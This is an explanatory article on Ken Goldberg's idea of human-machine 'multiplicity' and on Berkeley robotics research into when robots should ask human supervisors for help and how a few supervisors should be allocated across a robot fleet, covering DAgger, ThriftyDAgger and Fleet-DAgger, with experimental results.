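# Ken Goldberg's work on interactive fleet learning and human supervision of robots

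## Goldberg's idea of multiplicity and the problem of supervising many robots

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist and artist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs a robotics laboratory called AUTOLAB. For most of his career he has worked on grasping, or how a robot can pick up and hold an object it has not handled before. He also co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes machines that sort packages in warehouses. In any company with many such machines, the robots do most of the work alone but sometimes get stuck, and only a few people are there to help. Since about 2021, his laboratory has studied how to divide those people's time among the robots and how the robots can learn from the help so that they need less of it later.

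Two papers set out the basic approach. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rule for when a robot should call a person, and *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced rules for how a fleet should share several human supervisors. Ryan Hoque is the first author of both, and Goldberg is listed last, the usual place for the senior author. Both papers are narrow and technical, but in the years before them Goldberg had been arguing in public for a much wider idea about people and machines, which he calls multiplicity.

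### Multiplicity

Goldberg proposed the term "multiplicity" in January 2015, in the World Economic Forum's *Will machines make better decisions than humans?*. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been warning about the "Singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines overtake people. Goldberg thought this was the wrong thing to worry about, and wrote that the best decisions will come from diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines. He returned to the subject in a January 2019 commentary for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "Robots and the Return to Collaborative Intelligence", and in a longer essay from about the same time, *Multiplicity*. In the essay, he treats talk of a Singularity as a symptom of social polarisation, because people who talk this way imagine a new intelligence that is separate from people and above them.

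Much of what he has in mind already exists. When someone moves an email out of the spam folder, the filter's designers get a correction for a specific mistake. Search engines and film recommendations improve in a similar way from clicks, and Goldberg expects all of these systems to get worse if people stop supplying input. He extends the point to robots that share data over a network. The benefits he lists include "collective learning", in which one robot's experience improves the others, and the use of remote people to label images and help robots recover from errors. His laboratory later built something fairly close to a combination of these two.

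Why should diversity help? Goldberg's main exhibit is the random forest, a method that Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler developed at Berkeley. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a simple program that classifies data through a series of questions, and the forest's answer is the trees' combined vote. A little statistics gives the reason it works. Suppose *N* predictors are right on average, each with error variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

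ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*.

Averaging a hundred predictors cuts the variance to a hundredth if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if they all make the same errors (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.2, the variance never falls below a fifth of the original, however many predictors are added. Once the group is fairly large, making the predictors more varied therefore helps more than adding more of them. Variety alone is not enough, though, because independent voters who are each wrong more often than right do worse as a group as their number grows.

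Goldberg cites experiments in which the diversity of a group of people solving problems mattered more than their total IQ. In a 2020 interview with the Rotman School of Management, he called the random-forest result "formal proof" of something that also shows up in human teams. That is a stretch, because the mathematics concerns many predictors that pool their answers to the same question, whereas a person who takes over a robot arm overrides it. The formal model in *Fleet-DAgger* also leaves out diversity, since all its human supervisors behave identically and all its robots run the same program. The part of multiplicity that carries over to that work is the idea that people supply what the machines' data lack.

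Goldberg concedes in the essay that "more research is needed" on the best ways to combine groups of people with groups of machines. His description of multiplicity includes no rule for dividing the work and no measure for distinguishing good combinations from bad ones.

He did try to say what people would contribute, but that part has aged badly. The essay lists creativity, curiosity, imagination and empathy among the skills that AI and robots "cannot replicate". In the 2020 interview he expected no self-driving taxi "in our lifetime" and no dexterous robot within five or ten years. Since then, large models have passed the Turing test, as Goldberg (2025) wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, and Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. DeGeurin (2026) reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* that a robot in a French laundry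 had folded towels through an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success. Goldberg's view has shifted too. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave poetry as an example of how well language models can surprise him. Multiplicity is probably better off without a fixed list of human-only skills. It can rest on the weaker claim that robots at work keep meeting situations their training did not cover, and that a person can often handle those situations.

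His recent remarks fit the weaker claim. He told Scallan (2026), in *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, that a robot's success rate gets harder to improve as it nears 100%. He also estimated that the data available for training robots is equivalent to 10 to 100 years, compared with about 100,000 years for large language models. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg says one way to narrow this gap is to collect data while robots do paid work. If companies do this, their robots will still sometimes fail, and someone will have to deal with the failures.

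In a plenary talk at the robotics conference ICRA in June 2026, Goldberg compared the self-driving car makers Tesla and Waymo. According to Leiphone's edited translation, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, he said that Tesla has collected roughly fifty times as many miles of driving data, yet Waymo tends to do better on measures such as disengagements, the occasions when a person has to take over. He wanted to show that conventional engineering counts alongside data, though he allowed that Waymo's laser sensors might explain some of the gap. By using disengagements as a measure, he was also judging a robot partly by how seldom it needs a person.

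### Learning from demonstrations, and then from corrections

A common way to teach a robot a task is to demonstrate it. A person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. One such demonstrator, Fernando Flores, may spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). A learning program then fits a *policy*, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action like the one the person chose. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is called behavioural cloning.

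Imitation learning has a well-known weakness. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the examples a system meets in use resemble the ones it trained on. A robot's actions break this assumption because each one changes what the robot observes next. Suppose an arm grips a box slightly off-centre and the box tilts. The camera now shows a tilted box, which never appeared in the demonstrations because the demonstrator gripped boxes properly. The policy has no example to imitate, so its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*. Changes in the environment can also cause it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Goldberg described packages that swell in hot, humid weather, so that suction cups which held a flat box yesterday fail on a bulging one today. He compared the policy to a marksman who has practised on one target and suddenly faces another, twenty yards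 to the left.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the demonstrations. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be *T*ε. But a single error can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it may err at every remaining step. Since this can happen at any of the *T* steps and lead to as many as *T* mistakes, the expected total can reach *T*²ε. For a hundred-step task and an error rate of one in a thousand, that means up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, but in some problems the total does grow with the square of *T*.

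Their answer was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert gives some demonstrations, and the program trains a first policy on them. That policy then runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The program adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's mistakes lead to, which demonstrations miss.

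The guarantee that comes with the method has a condition worth knowing about. Some policy in the resulting series costs at most

*J*(π\*) + *uT*ε\_N + a constant,

where *J*(π\*) is the expert's own cost, ε\_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could have had on the states visited during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where an expert can put things right within a few steps, *u* stays small and the total grows only in line with *T*. Where a slip is beyond repair, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the square comes back. So corrections work best on mistakes from which there is a way back. A parcel that has slipped on the gripper is one of those. A parcel on the floor, out of the arm's reach, may not be.

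Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat the earlier methods on both. Mistakes matter little in a racing game, but in *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues objected that on a real car the method lets a half-trained policy drive while the expert only labels what it should have done. People steer by feeling how the car responds, and here they feel no response to their steering. In the version of DAgger that makes a weighted random choice between expert and learner at every step, they feel something like a lag. Either problem can make their labels worse.

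In HG-DAgger (HG for "human-gated"), the expert watches the learner drive, takes over when it enters a dangerous situation, steers back to safety and returns control. The program records the expert's actions only during these recoveries, when the expert has sole control of the car. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 new labels in each. HG-DAgger needed fewer labels to learn than DAgger or behavioural cloning, trained more steadily and drove more like a person.

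The test on a real car (with simulated obstacles) used two people for one vehicle, a safety driver who watched at all times and an expert. Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot danger and react to it. Someone monitoring many robots on screens would have much the same difficulty.

### Who decides when a person steps in

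A warehouse might have one supervisor for twenty robot arms, each lifting packages out of a bin with suction cups. Under the human-gated arrangement, the supervisor watches all twenty video feeds and takes control of an arm when something looks wrong. At three seconds a feed, one round takes a minute, and a package can twist off its suction cups in far less time. While the supervisor steers one arm, nobody is watching the other nineteen. Hoque and colleagues argue against human-gated help for fleets because people cannot concentrate on many robots at the same time and they tire over long periods.

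Under the *robot-gated* arrangement, each arm's software keeps estimating whether the arm needs help, for instance because the bin looks unlike anything in the training data. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the arm stops and alerts the supervisor. The supervisor can ignore the arms that are working well, and each intervention still gives the shared policy a correction to learn from, as in HG-DAgger.

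The drawback is that the fleet now depends on those estimates. Suppose an arm lifts the wrong parcel cleanly and drops it into the wrong bag. If its estimate stays low, it sends no alert, and a supervisor who is looking elsewhere misses a mistake they might have noticed on the screen. An arm whose estimate is too high asks for help with parcels it could have managed, which uses up the time of the one person available. Human-gated help doesn't rely on the robot's software to predict its own failures, but it does require a person's attention. Either approach is a realistic option for one robot, but only robot-gated help looks workable for a hundred.

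The problem remains even with more reliable robots. A hundred robots with the laundry robot's 99.5% success rate, each handling one item a minute, would get through 6,000 items an hour and fail on 30 of them, or one every two minutes on average. If each failure took a person five minutes to sort out, the fleet would need 150 minutes of human work every hour, enough to occupy two and a half people, and the failures would come at irregular intervals.

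The company running such a fleet therefore has to decide when a robot should stop and ask for help, since asking too often wastes people's time and asking too rarely lets failures through. When more robots ask for help than there are supervisors free, a person or a program has to choose which robots get it first. The company also has to decide how many supervisors to employ, weighing their wages against the work that idle robots leave undone.

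## Deciding when a robot should ask for help

### What an interruption costs

Helping a robot takes longer than the help itself. The supervisor has to put down other work, take over the controls and see what has gone wrong, and afterwards has to get back into whatever they were doing. For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues write the burden on the supervisor during one attempt at a task as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

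where *C* is the expected number of context switches from robot to person, *L* is the delay from switching over and back, and *I* is the expected number of actions the person takes each time. The unit is the time step, at one action per step. Suppose the delay is 15 steps. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 10 × (15 + 2) = 170 steps, and two interventions of ten actions each cost 2 × (15 + 10) = 50, although the person takes twenty actions in both cases. When switching is slow, a robot should ask rarely and keep the person long enough to get properly out of trouble.

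SafeDAgger, an early robot-gated method, is poorly suited to human supervisors because it can switch control back and forth too often. Zhang and Cho introduced it in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). They trained a second network to predict, without consulting the expert, whether the driving policy's next action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When the network predicts that it would, the expert takes control. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger, but the expert was a program, so interruptions didn't matter. The same prediction also decides when the robot gets control back. After one or two human actions, the predicted difference may fall below the threshold and then rise again a moment later, so the person has to return.

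*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter test for returning control to the robot than for requesting help. While the person is steering, the program can compare their action with the one the robot would have taken, instead of predicting the difference. The robot resumes only when that difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Thermostats have a similar gap between the temperatures at which they turn the heating on and off, which stops it from switching every few seconds.

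Goldberg and his colleagues tested LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and switched control between the robot and the supervisor 21 times, counting both directions. SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 and switched 53 times. The supervisor took more actions under LazyDAgger (43 against 34), but the total burden was lower as long as each switch took more than about 0.3 times as long as one action.

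With both methods, the robot asks for help when its action seems likely to differ from the person's. Hoque and colleagues came to see this as a poor way to decide when help is needed. A gripper moving through open air can safely take a different path from the person's, but even a small difference during a grasp can make it fail.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides

ThriftyDAgger uses two estimates instead, novelty and failure risk.

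The program estimates novelty using five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the human data. All five receive the same observation and propose an action, a short list of numbers for movement, rotation and the gripper. The program calculates the variance of each number across the five networks, then averages the variances. The networks tend to agree in situations that the data cover well and disagree in unfamiliar ones, where the data don't constrain their outputs.

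Failure risk is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is another network's estimate of the robot's chance of eventually reaching the goal if it takes its intended action and then follows its current policy. In training, the target value is 1 for a state that counts as reaching the goal. For any other state, the target is γ times the network's own estimate for the next state, with γ = 0.9999. Over many updates, high values spread back from the goal to states from which the robot usually succeeds, while values stay low where it tends to get stuck. Because γ is so close to 1, even 175 steps (the longest attempt allowed in the main experiment) reduce the value by less than 2%, so *Q* is close to a plain probability. The method requires a way to detect when the task has succeeded.

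A robot that asks for help only in novel states can miss risky ones, such as when it is threading a ring over a cylinder. Every demonstration includes the moment when the ring is just above the cylinder, so the state is familiar and the five networks may well agree. But there is little room for error, and a robot that often wedges the ring there should have a high failure risk.

The robot asks for help if either estimate exceeds its threshold. It regains control only when the difference between the person's action and its own is below the average for states in which a person has had control, and its failure risk is also below the median for the states it has visited. So a robot that asked for help because its risk was in the top 1% leaves the person in control at least until its risk is in the lower half.

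The supervisor chooses a budget, say 1%, for how often the robot may ask for help, and the program calculates the thresholds for asking from past states. With 10,000 past states, it ranks them by novelty and sets the novelty threshold so that the top 100 exceed it, then does the same for failure risk. The number of states that would trigger a request ranges from 100, if the two lists are identical, to 200, or twice the budget, if they don't overlap. Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for failure risk, so the budget is better read as a limit on each trigger. They suggest that it could also vary over time, for instance falling at night when fewer people are available.

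A weakness of ranking is that there is always a top 1%, however good or bad the robot is. A robot that has mastered its task will keep asking for help in its least certain moments, and one that is in trouble 20% of the time gets a threshold that only 1% of its past states exceed.

### What the experiments found

Hoque and colleagues ran their main test, the ring-and-cylinder task they call peg insertion, on a simulated arm. Every interactive method began with the same 30 human demonstrations, containing 2,687 actions, and then trained for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. The published totals of human actions include the demonstrations, but the table counts only the help given during those 10,000 steps.

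| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Successes without help (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without failure risk | 87 | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |

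ThriftyDAgger's policy performed best without help, ahead even of the human-gated HG-DAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk estimate led to 24 fewer successes. With help available after training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded every time. The version without the novelty estimate failed eight of its 20 assisted attempts and asked for help only 12 times, so failure risk alone seems to miss many cases where the robot needs help.

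ThriftyDAgger did less well on the number of human actions. It interrupted the person about as often as LazyDAgger but kept them four times as long. A person drove the robot for more than 40% of the training steps despite a budget of 1%, because the budget limits how many requests begin but not how long they last. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger took more of the person's time than LazyDAgger at any switching delay, and less than SafeDAgger only if the delay was longer than about ten steps.

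This also makes the success rates harder to compare, because ThriftyDAgger's policy had far more corrections to learn from, which may explain some of its lead. The extra data can't explain all of it, since the version without novelty had many more human actions than HG-DAgger and still did worse. But no other method had close to 4,153 human actions, so the experiment can't separate the value of asking at the right moments from the value of keeping the person longer. The totals also come from a single training run for each method, and another run might have come out differently.

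Results on two other tasks were closer. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 52 of 100 attempts, HG-DAgger in 56, LazyDAgger in 40 and SafeDAgger in 3. After the demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions than HG-DAgger, about 4,200 compared with 2,900. Novelty mattered much more here than failure risk, since successes fell to 8 without the novelty estimate and to 31 without the risk estimate.

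The other task used a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, and both succeeded in all 15 with help. This comparison is fairer because the two methods used similar amounts of human data (347 and 301 actions after the demonstrations), though a gap of two attempts could easily be chance. The results are fairly good evidence that a robot can choose when to get help about as usefully as a person who watches it the whole time.

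Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, all doing peg insertion. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and participants handled requests in the order they arrived. Between requests, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. Under HG-DAgger, participants did not play the game because they had to watch all three robots.

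With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, against 5.1 with both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found more pairs of cards, 33.0 against 20.9 with LazyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger. This time ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest human actions, 179 per session against LazyDAgger's 220, so more human time can't account for the better result. Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally for mental demand and frustration, and rated the other two higher. Watching three robots was hard work under HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in what felt like the same situation.

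Even so, the participants spent 365 of the session's 625 seconds teleoperating the three robots. If the demand grew in proportion to the number of robots, five would take up nearly all of one person's time, leaving almost none for the card game. These robots had started from only thirty demonstrations, and a better-trained fleet should ask for help less often. Still, conditions in a warehouse would be very different from those in a study with ten people and simulated robots.

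### The robot that is confidently wrong

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger depends on the accuracy of both its estimates. The worse error is when a robot is about to fail but does not ask for help because both estimates are low.

The formula behind the random forest helps explain how five networks can miss a mistake. If each network's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance among the networks, which novelty measures, averages (1 − ρ)σ². This leaves out the shared part of the error, ρσ². At ρ = 0.9, the disagreement reflects only a tenth of the error variance. The correlation could well be high here, because the five networks have the same design and learn from overlapping samples of the same data. If the demonstrator only picked up rigid boxes, all five may predict the same grip for a soft bag as for a box.

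The estimate of failure risk may also miss the mistake. Hoque and colleagues trust that estimate only near states in its training data and rely on novelty elsewhere. If the networks happen to agree in an unfamiliar state, neither estimate is reliable.

Even in early experiments, robots sometimes failed to ask for help when they needed it. In the cloth-folding trials, both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not ask for help, although its action was far from what the person would have done. SafeDAgger had three such cases. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes both a missed request and an unnecessary one in simulated driving. When a car in front turned sharply to the right, the expert wanted to step in, but the networks' disagreement gave no warning of the safety violation. With a better-trained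 driving policy, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the car was handling properly.

That example involves only disagreement, not ThriftyDAgger's estimate of failure risk. Cai and colleagues also compared the full ThriftyDAgger with their own method, which learns from earlier corrections to predict when the expert would object to the car's action. After 2,000 steps of expert help, ThriftyDAgger's policy completed 58% of test drives and theirs completed 82%, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's policy was also slower to match the expert during training in situations that called for hard braking or a sharp turn. The expert was again a trained program, so the comparison did not test the effects of human inconsistency or fatigue.

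In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) found the opposite error on real robot arms, where ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during attempts that were going well, especially early in training. Their alternative uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help when the estimate drops sharply or stalls. After two rounds of corrections, the success rate at stacking blocks had risen from 65% to 80% with this trigger but fallen to 55% with ThriftyDAgger's. ThriftyDAgger finished slightly ahead at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, 50% to 45%, a difference of one attempt in twenty.

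Progress has the advantage of depending on what has happened in the world rather than on whether the policy's networks agree. But the trigger fires only after signs of failure appear, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may take several seconds to notice repeated missed grasps. That delay is acceptable if the robot can try again, but help comes too late if the robot has already dropped a glass.

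### Adjusting the threshold

Some later methods keep an uncertainty threshold but adjust it according to how well the robot is doing. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a target, such as a minimum success rate or a *sensitivity*, the share of the robot's wrong actions for which it asks for help. A user who can't tolerate missed requests would choose a high sensitivity and accept more interruptions.

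Nobody checks the actions a robot takes without asking for help, so ASkDAgger has to estimate how often the robot should have asked but didn't. When the robot does ask, it shows a person its planned action, and the person approves or corrects it. The program uses these answers to fit a curve relating the robot's uncertainty to its chance of being wrong, then uses the curve to guess whether each unchecked action was wrong.

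The robot also asks for help at random, with a probability of 20% per action in the robot experiments, so some checks fall on actions it was confident about. To reach a target sensitivity of 90%, the threshold needs to catch 87.5% of wrong actions, because the random checks should catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%.

Sensitivity stayed near the target in simulated pick-and-place tasks and on a real arm putting bolts into a model engine. Luijkx and colleagues' method also matched or beat ThriftyDAgger's success rates in simulation with fewer full demonstrations, since the person often only had to approve a plan. The method suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as picking or placing at a given spot, because a person can judge the plan before the robot carries it out.

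The random checks are the most direct way to catch a robot that is confidently wrong, but they add a lot of work for human supervisors. In a fleet that handles 6,000 items an hour, checking a fifth of them would mean 1,200 checks an hour. A 90% target also lets one wrong action in ten through without a call for help.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system that adjusts itself separately for each task. A network predicts how the scene will change over the next few moments. One test then checks whether the predicted future resembles the moments before earlier human interventions, and another checks whether it is far from anything in the robot's experience. As people intervene less in a task, the system loosens the threshold for "far", so the robot asks for help less often.

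Over three rounds of training, robots with human help succeeded more than 95% of the time, both in simulation and on real arms. Sirius-Fleet also did better than ThriftyDAgger on five simulated tasks when Liu and colleagues gave both the same target rate of intervention. The tasks were slow, and a person could easily correct a mistake by remote control. Only five people served as operators.

Judging a robot's skill by interventions can miss failures. After the first round, in which people watch everything, they look at a robot only when it calls for help. If a robot fails without calling, no one intervenes, which looks the same as success, and the threshold could loosen when it should tighten. Random checks like ASkDAgger's would be one protection against this.

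A robot can also correctly detect that it is in trouble and still gain little from asking for help, for instance if the supervisor is new to the job. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy for robots exploring an area. The policy learns from how useful past interventions were and how well the robot was performing alone, and it calls the supervisor when help is likely to make a difference. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, it reduced unnecessary alerts and improved the support that novices received, without worsening experts' performance.

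## Assigning a few supervisors to many robots

When a hundred robots share ten supervisors, twenty may ask for help at the same time, and a good threshold for asking doesn't determine which ten get it. Most earlier research treated this as a scheduling problem in which the robots' abilities never change. For Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues added learning, so each assignment helps one robot now and may also produce corrections that improve all the others. These effects can conflict, because standing a fallen robot back up restores its output immediately but gives the fleet nothing to learn from, while steering a robot through an unfamiliar situation may later improve the other ninety-nine.

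Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, calls the wider approach "supervised autonomy," in which people handle the robots' failures so that a company can deploy a fleet before it is reliable.

### The model

Hoque and colleagues named their setting *interactive fleet learning* (IFL). In it, *M* supervisors oversee a much larger number of robots, *N*. Each robot works on its own copy of the same task, for example at its own bin in a warehouse. Unlike robots in a swarm, they do not coordinate. They all run the same policy, so they act differently only when their situations differ.

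Time passes in steps, and at each step an allocation policy fills in a grid of zeros and ones with a row for each robot and a column for each supervisor. The entry α\_ij is 1 if supervisor *j* is helping robot *i*. The grid must satisfy

Σ\_j α\_ij ≤ 1 for every robot *i*, and Σ\_i α\_ij ≤ 1 for every supervisor *j*,

which means at most one supervisor per robot and one robot per supervisor.

If a robot is in a state it cannot leave by itself, such as lying on its side, the supervisor performs a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of steps and adds no training data. Otherwise the supervisor teleoperates it, choosing one action per step. As in DAgger, the program adds these actions from every supervisor to a common dataset and retrains the policy that all the robots share.

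The model assumes that all supervisors would do the same thing in the same state, understand each robot's situation perfectly, and switch between robots instantly. The last assumption is surprising after ThriftyDAgger, where switching delay was a central part of the supervisor's burden. The model also leaves out network delays and assumes that every hard reset takes equally long.

### Fleet-DAgger's rule

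Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation policies that differ only in how they score the robots. At each step, the policy gives every robot a priority score of zero or more. A supervisor partway through a hard reset finishes it, and one who has been teleoperating for less than a minimum time continues. The policy then assigns the free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor who has reached the minimum time stays with the same robot if it still ranks high enough. A robot with a score of zero gets no supervisor, even if some are idle.

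The minimum intervention time keeps supervisors from switching rapidly between robots. In simulation, a minimum of five steps gave a better return on human time than a minimum of one step or of twenty or more. Long interventions keep people away from other robots and produce poorer training data, because the longer a person controls the robot, the more the data resemble ordinary demonstrations.

Methods designed for one robot can supply the scores used to rank a fleet. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger ranks the most uncertain robots first, followed by stuck ones. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger uses the same order but replaces uncertainty with a weighted sum of novelty and failure risk, so that each robot has a single score.

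Hoque and colleagues proposed a new ordering, C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. Stuck robots come first, then those above an uncertainty threshold, then those above a threshold for *violation risk*, the estimated chance of entering a state that requires a hard reset. This differs from ThriftyDAgger's failure risk because a robot can fail at its task without being in danger of getting stuck, as when an arm hovers over a parcel forever. The estimate of violation risk comes from a network trained on recorded mishaps, which were scarce for some tasks. In nearly 20,000 recorded steps, a simulated humanoid fell 376 times, but a robot hand dropped its cube only 47 times.

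Suppose there are six robots and two free supervisors. Robot A has fallen. B and C are above the uncertainty threshold, with B the more uncertain. D is above the risk threshold, and E and F are below both. C.U.R. ranks A first, followed by B, C and D. It gives E and F a score of zero, so they would get no help even if there were six supervisors. One supervisor resets A and the other teleoperates B. If each job takes at least five steps, C and D must operate without help for that long. If D falls in the meantime, it moves to the top of the list and the next free supervisor has to reset it.

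For an initial period, C.U.R. gives stuck robots a score of zero, so the two supervisors would teleoperate B and C and leave A on the floor. C.U.R. does this because a robot with a poor policy soon falls again, and early resets take time that supervisors could spend teaching. When Hoque and colleagues ran a humanoid policy trained only on demonstrations, the hundred robots fell 11,925 times in 10,000 steps and never completed the task. At five steps per reset, picking them up took about 60% of the ten supervisors' time.

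The initial period lasted between 250 and 2,500 steps, depending on the task. Robots can sit idle for a quarter of a simulated run without consequence, but a warehouse manager might not accept that much downtime.

### What the simulations found

Hoque and colleagues released their test environments as the IFL Benchmark, open-source software that can simulate a large fleet on a single graphics processor. The main experiments used three tasks: a two-legged humanoid walking, a four-legged robot called ANYmal walking, and a four-fingered Allegro Hand manipulating a cube. Each run had 100 robots, 10 supervisors and 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The supervisors were programs already trained to do the tasks well, so the simulations do not measure the effects of human fatigue, distraction or disagreement.

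C.U.R. completed more tasks than every alternative in all three environments. It also needed fewer hard resets in the two walking tasks, and its robots spent almost no time idle after the initial period. Each simplified version that Hoque and colleagues tried, including one without the initial period, completed fewer tasks.

With the robot hand, C.U.R. had more hard resets than the alternatives. The researchers' explanation is that the task was too hard to learn in the time available, so each robot soon dropped its cube again after a supervisor reset it. This makes the number of resets an awkward measure, since a robot can't drop its cube again until someone resets it.

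Some of C.U.R.'s advantage in tasks completed during training could come from supervisors rescuing the right robots at the right moments, rather than from the robots learning more. *Fleet-DAgger* separates these effects in an appendix, which reports how the trained policies performed over another 10,000 steps with hard resets but no teleoperation. The table shows tasks completed, with hard resets in brackets.

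| Allocation during training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Random | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | not tested | not tested | 4,296 (1,398) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| Supervisor program itself | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

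C.U.R. did much less well on this test. With the humanoid, its lead over random assignment was smaller than the variation between runs. With ANYmal, it tied with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, though with fewer falls. With the hand, random assignment produced a policy that completed 22% more tasks than C.U.R.'s. C.U.R. had been ahead with the hand during training, so much of that lead probably came from well-timed help rather than from teaching the robots better.

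The largest differences are between the top row and the rest. The policy trained only on demonstrations did very badly, even though it received extra demonstrations to match the human time that C.U.R. used. Random allocation used about the same amount of human time and did far better. For learning, having people correct robots while they work seems to matter much more than which robots they correct.

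Robots sometimes learn more when supervisors are assigned at random than by a careful ranking, possibly because robots with the same policy tend to be uncertain about the same things. The ten highest scores may then belong to ten robots with nearly the same problem. In a post about a later allocation method, Oguzhan A. (2024) explains that ranking robots by score tends to gather redundant data in this way. Random assignment spreads the supervisors over more varied situations. Hoque and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the result with the hand.

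The later method, called Adaptive Submodular Allocation, values a whole group of robots rather than scoring them one at a time. For a group *X* and reliable network connections, the value is

*f*(*X*) = Σ\_i max\_{j in X} *M*\_ji,

where *M*\_ji is how much supervising robot *j* is worth to robot *i*. The program picks robots one by one, each time taking the one that adds the most. To return to the six robots, suppose B and C have almost the same problem, so that helping either is worth 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. Helping D is worth 0.6 to D and nothing to anyone else. Choosing B gives a value of 1.9. Adding C would then raise the total by only 0.1, while adding D would raise it by 0.6, so the second supervisor goes to D even though C's own need is greater.

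The method also learns which robots' connections tend to drop and avoids assigning supervisors to robots they may not be able to reach. Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, tested it with 100 simulated robots in four environments, under network conditions that included real 5G data. It improved the return on human effort by up to 3.37 times, a gain that combines the effects of varied data and of coping with bad connections.

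### Robots that only look uncertain

Hoque and colleagues also tested Fleet-DAgger on four real robot arms with two human supervisors. The arms belonged to two robots in laboratories about a kilometre apart, according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023). Each arm pushed a small cube across a wooden surface to a target, choosing at each step which of the cube's four sides to push. A supervisor could choose the push over the internet, or reset the cube by hand if it hit the edge or moved out of reach.

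C.U.R. again completed the most tasks with the fewest resets, but only by a small margin. The supervisors were authors of the paper, and each method had three trials of 250 steps. With two people for four arms, the allocation policy also matters less than it would with ten people for a hundred robots.

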